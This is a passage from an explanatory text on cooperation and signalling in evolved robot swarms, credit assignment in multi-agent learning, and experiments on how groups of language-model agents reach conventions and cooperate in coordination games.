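Biologists can rarely measure $b$ and $c$ in real animals, but experimenters can set them for robots. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item, worth $c$, or give it up so that the seven others split a reward of $b$. Each robot was controlled by a small neural network whose connections were set by 33 genes. In each generation, robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutation.

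The researchers set relatedness by cloning. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, two robots picked at random are clones of each other three times in four, so $r$ is 0.75. If keeping an item earns 1 point and sharing it gives the others 4 points in total, then in a group with $r = 0.5$ the sharer's clones receive 2 points on average. The sharer's genes lose 1 point and gain 2, so sharing spreads.

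Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$), and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations. Robots came to share most of their food when $r$ exceeded $c/b$ and very little when it was lower. When the two were equal, they shared about half, as they had at the start, but the amount varied widely between populations. Unrelated robots hardly shared, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit. Hamilton's rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, which his original derivation excludes. However, the reward from one shared item never depended on how many other robots shared, whereas in real colonies it often does.

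*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a related experiment that separates coordination from the dilemma. Ten robots could push small tokens alone, or large tokens in groups of at least two. A small token earned its pusher 1 point, while a large one earned all ten robots 1 point each. With only large tokens in the arena, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. When the researchers added small tokens, unrelated robots pushed those instead, while clones mostly kept pushing the large ones. A large token earned ten points in total, but it was harder to move and earned each pusher no more than a small one.

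### When signals became misleading

Floreano and colleagues used robots to study signals. Ten robots shared an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by the colour of the floor next to them. It gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

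The researchers made each colony from either clones or unrelated robots. They also varied the level of selection, breeding either from the best fifth of individual robots or from all members of the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, with 100 colonies per run.

| Colony members | Selection among | Colony's score, compared with robots without lights | How robots used the light |
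|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Higher | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individuals | Higher | Near the food or near the poison |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Higher | Near the food or near the poison |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower | Away from the food |

Warnings were most reliable in the first combination, clones under colony-level selection. Where these robots had evolved to signal poison, they lit up 82 per cent of the time when they detected it, against 18 and 24 per cent in the second and third rows. Among these clones, colonies that signalled food scored 260 on average and those that signalled poison 197. Shared interests had solved the dilemma, but a coordination problem remained, and no population switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled robots that still responded in the old way,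 so colonies that signalled poison were stuck with it, much like ants on an old trail.

Misleading signals evolved only when the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed blue light at random, and since many of them gathered at the food, more of the light was there. Robots therefore evolved to approach blue light. Robots that then lit up elsewhere drew competitors away from the food, and this behaviour spread. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light after 500 generations, although the attraction had weakened.

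### Giving learners a common interest

Breeding from whole colonies resembles giving every learning agent the group's total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that receives the sum of both payoffs earns 2 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, which removes the dilemma. Shared reward also gave Aina and Ha's tunnel robots a reason to stay idle when the tunnel was full.

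An agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Suppose that a better action delivers half a pellet more per trial, and that one robot's deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 1. To estimate that difference with a standard error half its size, a robot that sees its own deliveries needs to try each action 32 times. If it sees only the total of 100 such robots, the standard deviation is 10 and it needs to try each action 3,200 times. Selection in the light experiment may have had the same problem. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots did worst under colony-level selection, probably because a poor robot in a good colony reproduced as well as the others in its colony.

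Cloning resembles giving all agents identical policies. If two agents share a policy that cooperates with probability $p$, each earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ on average. A designer who tests whole policies and keeps the best will therefore end up with full cooperation, as evolution did with clones. But if the agents pool their experience and credit each action only with the acting agent's own payoff, defecting still earns 1 more against any given partner, so the agents learn to defect. Sharing a policy gives agents a reason to cooperate only if something makes a change in one agent count as a change in both, as the similarity score did.

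*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that simulated robots evolved to help each other often when paired with their own clones, but helped less often than expected by chance when paired with random partners.

A difference reward deals with credit assignment directly. If $G$ is the group's total and $G_{-i}$ is what the total would have been without agent $i$, the agent's reward is

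$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. Researchers call a reward with this property aligned. Subtracting the second term also cancels most of the effect of other agents' luck. A robot that delivers two pellets but blocks others from delivering three gets $-1$, so it would do better to stay at home and get 0.

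But $G_{-i}$ has to be calculated, which is easy in a simulation that can be rerun without the agent. A fuller method averages an agent's contribution over every possible subset of the group, but *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) notes that the computation time grows exponentially with the size of the group. Thirty robots have about a billion subsets. A real robot cannot replay events, and it usually doesn't know $G$ either.

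### Estimating one's effect from collisions

In *Swarms can be rational*, Kaminka (2025) proposes that a robot use time, which it can always measure. A forager alternates between avoiding collisions and searching or carrying freely. Each stage starts with a collision, which robot $i$ takes time $C_i$ to resolve, and then the robot works freely for time $P_i$ until the next one. Kaminka assumes that the swarm gains $\beta$ for each second of free time and loses $\alpha$ for each second of avoidance, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not learning rates. The robot's own part of the total is then $\beta P_i - \alpha C_i$.

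For the total without the robot, he assumes that the collision would not have happened. Every other robot $j$ would have worked through the whole stage and earned $\beta(P_j + C_j)$ instead of $\beta P_j - \alpha C_j$. The absent robot itself would have contributed 0. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta_i = \beta P_i - \alpha C_i - (\alpha+\beta)\sum_{j \neq i} C_j$$

The robot does not know the other robots' avoidance times, so it replaces each with its own average from earlier collisions, $\bar C_i$. It also counts only the $n$ robots in its neighbourhood, including itself:

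$$\Delta_i \approx \beta P_i - \alpha C_i - (n-1)(\alpha+\beta)\,\bar C_i$$

Suppose three robots meet at the nest entrance, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a stage of 20 seconds. One of them, whose average avoidance time so far is 5 seconds, can push in or back off.

| | Push in | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| Own avoidance and free time | 2 s, 18 s | 6 s, 14 s |
| The same for each of the other two | 10 s, 10 s | 3 s, 17 s |
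| Selfish reward, $P_i - C_i$ | 16 | 8 |
| Total for the three robots | 16 | 36 |
| Exact $\Delta_i$ | −24 | −4 |
| The robot's estimate of $\Delta_i$ | −4 | −12 |

Backing off raises both the total and the exact reward by 20. But the robot's estimate, like the selfish reward, is still higher for pushing. The last term of the estimate is 20 for both actions, because the robot cannot see how long it held up the others this time.

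The term can still change behaviour when an action affects how soon the next collision comes. Suppose backing off clears the entrance, so the robot gets 24 free seconds instead of 14. The selfish reward per second is $16/20 = 0.8$ for pushing and $18/30 = 0.6$ for backing off. Subtracting the charge of 20 from each total changes these to $-0.2$ and about $-0.07$, so a robot that maximises reward per second now backs off. The estimate acts as a fixed penalty for each collision, larger in a crowd. It should discourage actions that lead straight to another collision, but not actions that harm others without affecting the robot itself.

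Kaminka acknowledges that using the robot's own average has no formal basis, and that nobody has proved robots learning this way reach the best joint outcome. But he reports that over 15 years, learning with these time-based rewards has consistently beaten hand-tuned collision methods. The reward depends on time being a good stand-in for results. When the robots' foraging program worked badly, they sometimes learnt to move about while achieving essentially nothing.

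An earlier reward from the same researchers was the share of time a robot lost to collisions. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, found that robots often learnt to reduce their own share at the others' expense. But this selfish reward sometimes worked. In tests with real robots on a tabletop, each robot could evade a collision for either half a second or ten seconds. Four robots retrieved the most items when all used the short move. With eight, a roughly even mixture of the two did best, and the robots learnt it from the selfish reward. The result also counts against giving every agent an identical policy, unless the policy lets identical robots take different roles.

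### Foraging with very little memory

Small robots also have little memory for what they learn. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) lists common models with 2 to 192 kilobytes. A robot with eight sensors that each report "neighbour" or "clear" can distinguish $2^8 = 256$ situations. If each sensor also reported which of eight directions the neighbour was heading, it would have nine possible readings, and the robot could distinguish $9^8$, or about 43 million, situations.

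They therefore gave each sensor its own small learner. When a neighbour comes within four centimetres, each learner recommends one of eight directions, and a fixed procedure combines the recommendations into probabilities and draws one direction. All the learners then receive the same reward, the estimated $\Delta_i$. The robot has 16 sensor states to learn about instead of 256, or 72 instead of 43 million.

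Shtossel and Kaminka simulated 4 to 36 robots collecting pucks. They allowed 12 simulated hours for learning, followed by a 20-minute test, and repeated each test 20 times. They compared the modular robots with robots that learned about all 256 situations, robots that chose directions at random, and robots that always steered towards the free space closest to their current heading.

With the base in the middle of the arena and up to 12 robots, random choice did as well as the other methods. From 28 robots, the full learner collected the most, while the modular robots roughly matched the fixed rule. Placing the base near a corner caused more collisions, and every method collected less, in some cases 2.5 times less. There the modular robots beat the full learner in sparse groups but fell behind as the number of robots grew. With two bases, they beat random choice but struggled to match the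 fixed rule. The modular method saves a great deal of memory, but learning beat a simple rule mainly in dense groups.

When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the aligned reward with the selfish $P_i - C_i$, the full learner did much worse, but the modular robots did as well as before. Only the full learner's results therefore suggest that alignment matters, and the researchers have no explanation for the difference.

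### Where the comparison with ants holds

Ant workers mostly share interests because they are related, police one another and, in some species, are sterile. The comparison therefore suits robots with a single owner, who can give them a shared or difference reward, but not trading programs or delivery robots that belong to competing firms. Kaminka and Douchan note that robots from different organisations need incentives to cooperate. A trail would help such robots find a route but would not give them a reason to share what they found.

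Ants also inherit much of their behaviour. Natural selection has adjusted how they lay and follow trails over many generations, so a young worker joins a colony in which everyone already uses the same system. Floreano and Keller's robots learnt nothing during their lives, since only mutation and selection changed their networks. In the light experiment, one run took 500,000 one-minute colony trials, nearly a year of simulated time. Independent learners, by contrast, have to work out how to write and read a signal while their peers are doing the same. Ants are more comparable to agents that a designer trains together and then leaves unchanged, or to simple agents with fixed rules.

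An ant's trail is reliable because the ant that lays it benefits, through its relatives, when others find the food. Agents with a shared reward have a similar reason to leave honest traces, but competing agents may not, as the blue lights show. Some traces, such as a worn path, an emptied food patch or the movement of a load that several robots hold, are harder to fake. Even self-interested agents can rely on these to some extent, because they are by-products of what other agents had to do anyway.

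Even if all its members are honest, a group can be deceived by outsiders. Caterpillars of some blue butterflies imitate the scent of *Myrmica* ants, which carry them into the nest and feed them. Software agents in an open marketplace are much more exposed to this kind of deception than robots in a locked warehouse. Even a few outsiders could do harm, since fifteen trained agents were enough to steer 300 ants in a simulation by Pitteri and colleagues.

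A group can fail even when every member is honest and wants the same thing. Army ants are nearly blind and follow the trail of the ants in front. A group that loses the main column can end up following its own trail in a circle, called an ant mill, until the ants die of exhaustion. Any group that relies on reinforced traces can get stuck this way, whatever its rewards. Agents that are still learning can discover that circling brings no reward, but agents with frozen policies cannot, so they need a limit on how strong a trace can get, or some members that ignore it.

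But agents can gain from traces without having common interests. In another test, Floreano and colleagues forced robots to flash at random, and the robots evolved to approach the light because more of them were near the food. Each robot used the others for its own benefit. A mark at the mouth of a tunnel can work between strangers, since the robot inside and the one arriving both lose if they block each other. The writer has a reason to mislead only when the reader's response harms it. If there had been room for all ten robots at the food, a light there would not have harmed the robot that lit it, but a selfish robot would also have had no reason to switch it on.

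## Do language-model agents coordinate on sparse cues?

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of writing to continue text. Developers usually train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions. In the experiments below, each agent is a separate copy of such a model. The researchers give it the rules of a game and a short record of what it has seen, and it answers with a move. The agents' weights don't change during play, so, like the agents of Weis and colleagues, they adapt only by reading the record.

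These experiments test whether a group can coordinate with little information, but they reveal little about how its members learnt to do so. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of the game, while a language model's training text may have described it many times. The models in these studies are also older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so newer models may not fail in the same ways.

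### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, two agents meet, each picks a name, and both gain if the names match. This is a coordination problem, because any name will do as long as everyone uses it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

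With each of the four models tested, all the agents came to use the same letter. With three of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

When choosing between two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter that had just matched 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents meet the more common letter more often, so more of them switch to it and its lead grows, much as happens on the ants' bridge.

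However, the agents did not settle on the two letters equally often, even when single agents had no initial preference. Asked 10,000 times with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. The bias appeared after two mismatches, so a test of a single agent with no history would miss it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had played the letters in the opposite order returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

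Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number depended on the model and the letter. When the weaker letter was the convention, a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents (2 per cent) was enough, whereas Llama 2 groups needed as many as 67 per cent.

### Larger groups and sparser networks

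Running a language model for every move takes a lot of computation. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by recording how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then simulating agents that drew their moves from these records. Limiting the choice to two words kept the number of memories manageable. Each encounter had four possible outcomes, so there were $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible memories of five encounters, plus a few hundred shorter ones.

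Chance mattered less as groups grew. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, leaving a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories to decide it.

This affects whether such an agreement counts as a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose that a norm must be a regularity that a group's members maintain through their reactions to one another, and that similar groups must be able to end up with different regularities. The small groups can meet the last condition. A large group that always picks the same word does not, so it has no norm, although its agents still influence one another.

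Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same records to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents that met only their neighbours on a network. With four neighbours each, agents based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as in a group where anyone could meet anyone. With 16 neighbours, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions.

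Neighbours can also agree while the group stays divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each linked to three others. By the end, agents chose the same letter in 85 to almost 100 per cent of meetings on average, but different clusters often kept different letters. Agents that linked clusters matched less often than their peers because they met conflicting conventions. When agents remembered ten encounters instead of two, more letters stayed in use, probably because old encounters kept influencing them after their neighbours had changed letters.

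The study also compared two explanations of how the agents chose. Suppose an agent has played C twice and its partner played F both times. If the agent learnt only from its own rewards, it would know that C did badly but have no reason to prefer F to the eight other letters it had not tried. If it followed a rule called fictitious play, it would expect its partner to play F again and choose F too. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better, so they seem to use what they see of their partners more directly than a Q-learner that values only its own actions.

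Randomness in the models' answers can speed up or slow down agreement. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), up to 150 agents built up lists of words without any reward for agreeing. When an agent heard a word, the model accepted or rejected it, and accepting it made both agents drop all their other words. More randomness slowed agreement with Llama 3.1 8B, because agents often accepted words they did not know and abandoned their own, but it sped up agreement with Phi-3. At the lowest randomness setting, Phi-3 agents collected about 30 words each and had still not agreed when the simulation ended.

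### Could the agreement come from shared training data?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published research. They described the naming game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and said that an agent should repeat a choice that has just worked. Many also predicted that the game would end in agreement.

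Shared training could produce agreement in several ways, and the experiments control for some better than others. The simplest is that all the agents prefer the same option. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents already preferred it, so that agreement came from the model. Experimenters can control for this by leaving out such favourites, shuffling the list of options and testing agents with an empty memory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did this with 2,000 prompts and found that the ten letters were about equally popular. Two such agents would match by chance about one time in ten, so later agreement needs another explanation.

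The network simulations give the best evidence that the models had not memorised which outcome to produce. In simulations using the same recorded responses from GPT-4o, every fully mixed group of 100,000 agents settled on "she" over "he", while every group in which each agent had four neighbours settled on "he". The model's training was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from who met whom. Such reversals were rare, though. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

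*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adds that every model the researchers asked believed it was playing against one partner. Agents acting on this belief would stick to their first successful letter, so different pairs would settle on different letters. The agents were more flexible than that, and stubborn minorities could change the agents' convention.

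None of these controls shows that the agents worked out the rule "repeat a success, otherwise copy your partner" during the game. They probably had it already. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of their agents' histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as the agent in 95 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94 per cent. Shared training data could explain this, but the rule could also simply be obvious. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an invented game that cannot be in their training data, which the naming-game experiments did not do.

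### Guessing a number together

In another coordination problem, each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents never see one another's guesses. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that learnt only whether the total was too high or too low and did not know the size of their group.

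Ten agents that make the same guess can only produce totals that are multiples of ten, so they cannot hit a target of 57. They have to behave differently from one another, like the robots at the tunnel. Riedl tried to encourage this by giving agents invented personalities and, in another condition, also asking them to think about what others might do. With 200 groups per condition, agents took on more distinct roles in both conditions, and most of all with the added instruction. But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly from those with plain instructions. In preliminary tests, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

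*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played the same game. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution when the models reasoned in writing before answering, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds.

| | 2–3 players, told the size of the error | 2–3 players, told only its direction | 10–17 players, told the size | 10–17 players, told only its direction |
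|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

In small groups that knew only the direction of the error, all three models were faster than people. But people gained much more than the models did from also knowing the error's size, and two of the models did worse with that information than without it.

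One reason is that the models overcorrected. On average, human groups corrected 77 per cent of an error in the next round, and groups of models corrected 139 per cent. If the total is 20 too low, the next total is about 5 too low for the human group and about 8 too high for the models. Overshooting by this much still shrinks the error over time, but correcting by more than twice the error makes it grow. For example, if the total is off by 20 and ten agents each try to fix a quarter of the error, they overshoot by 30.

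When people in the large groups knew the size of the error, 19 per cent of them kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer people for the others to adjust to. No model agent did this. People also improved from game to game, while most models hardly improved, although the models could see the earlier games.

Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, change its guess less often. They rewarded the model only when it kept its guess and gave a coherent reason, and it learnt to keep its guess more often. Because the reward was for keeping the guess and not for solving the game, this shows that training can change the habit, but not that agents would learn from the group's results that keeping a guess helps.

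### Moving on a grid with a local view

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, which is closer to the setting of ants and robots. Each agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it and can send short anonymous messages to nearby agents. The five tasks include gathering food, cornering prey and pushing an obstacle out of an exit. The agents share a goal, so the tasks are mainly coordination problems.

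Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, five times on each task. No model was best on every task, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero at moving an irregular obstacle. Some agents crowded together and blocked access to the food or the nest, as untrained robots do in a tunnel. Others lost the nest's location once it dropped out of their record of the last five views.

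Widening the agents' view from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells generally raised scores, but a 7 by 7 view added little and slightly lowered the score for pushing. Messages often predicted an agent's next action better than what it saw did, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success, so the agents evidently reacted to messages without gaining much from them.

*LLM-Foraging* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A conventional controller moves each simulated robot, and the model only chooses among the controller's existing actions at three decision points.

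### Hearing that the opponent is similar

In the tasks so far, agents had little or nothing to gain by exploiting one another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a social dilemma, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model was told how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave ten answers at each score. As in the theory of similarity-based cooperation, the score does not identify the opponent.

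Without a score, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The exception, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random whatever the score. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0 per cent and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70 per cent, at a score of 80 per cent and went back to defecting at higher scores.

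The models' written reasoning helps to explain the split. Many treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. Suppose two agents plan to cooperate, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. One considers defecting and believes that, if it does, its opponent will do the same with probability $b$. It then expects

$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 4 = 4 - 3b$$

which is less than the 3 it gets for cooperating if $b$ is above one third. With the payoffs in the experiment, the threshold was one half, so the models needed somewhat more similarity than this calculation requires.

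GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker that its own choice could not affect, and on that view defecting always earns more. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, while under causal decision theory only the effects of the choice matter. The similarity score does not settle the disagreement. In the theory of similarity-based cooperation, a designer who makes an agent defect more also changes the score its partner sees. Here the score stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by defecting against a trusting partner.

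Shared training data plays a different role here because it is one reason two models might really be similar. A model could still be repeating a familiar argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the models' choices changed much as the formula predicts when the researchers changed the payoffs. Cooperation fell in a game with more than two players, and some models cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference.

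The source of the score made little difference. The researchers named ten sources, from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted scores based on coin tosses or dice, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores for five models and let them play. The average payoff would be 1 if every model defected and 2 if every model cooperated. Pairs averaged 1.73 when the score was the share of moral questions they had answered alike, but only 1.02 when it was their agreement on a very hard exam, because their exam answers seldom matched. When the models instead judged their similarity themselves by reading each other's exam answers and explanations, the average rose to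 1.62, although they were no more alike than before.
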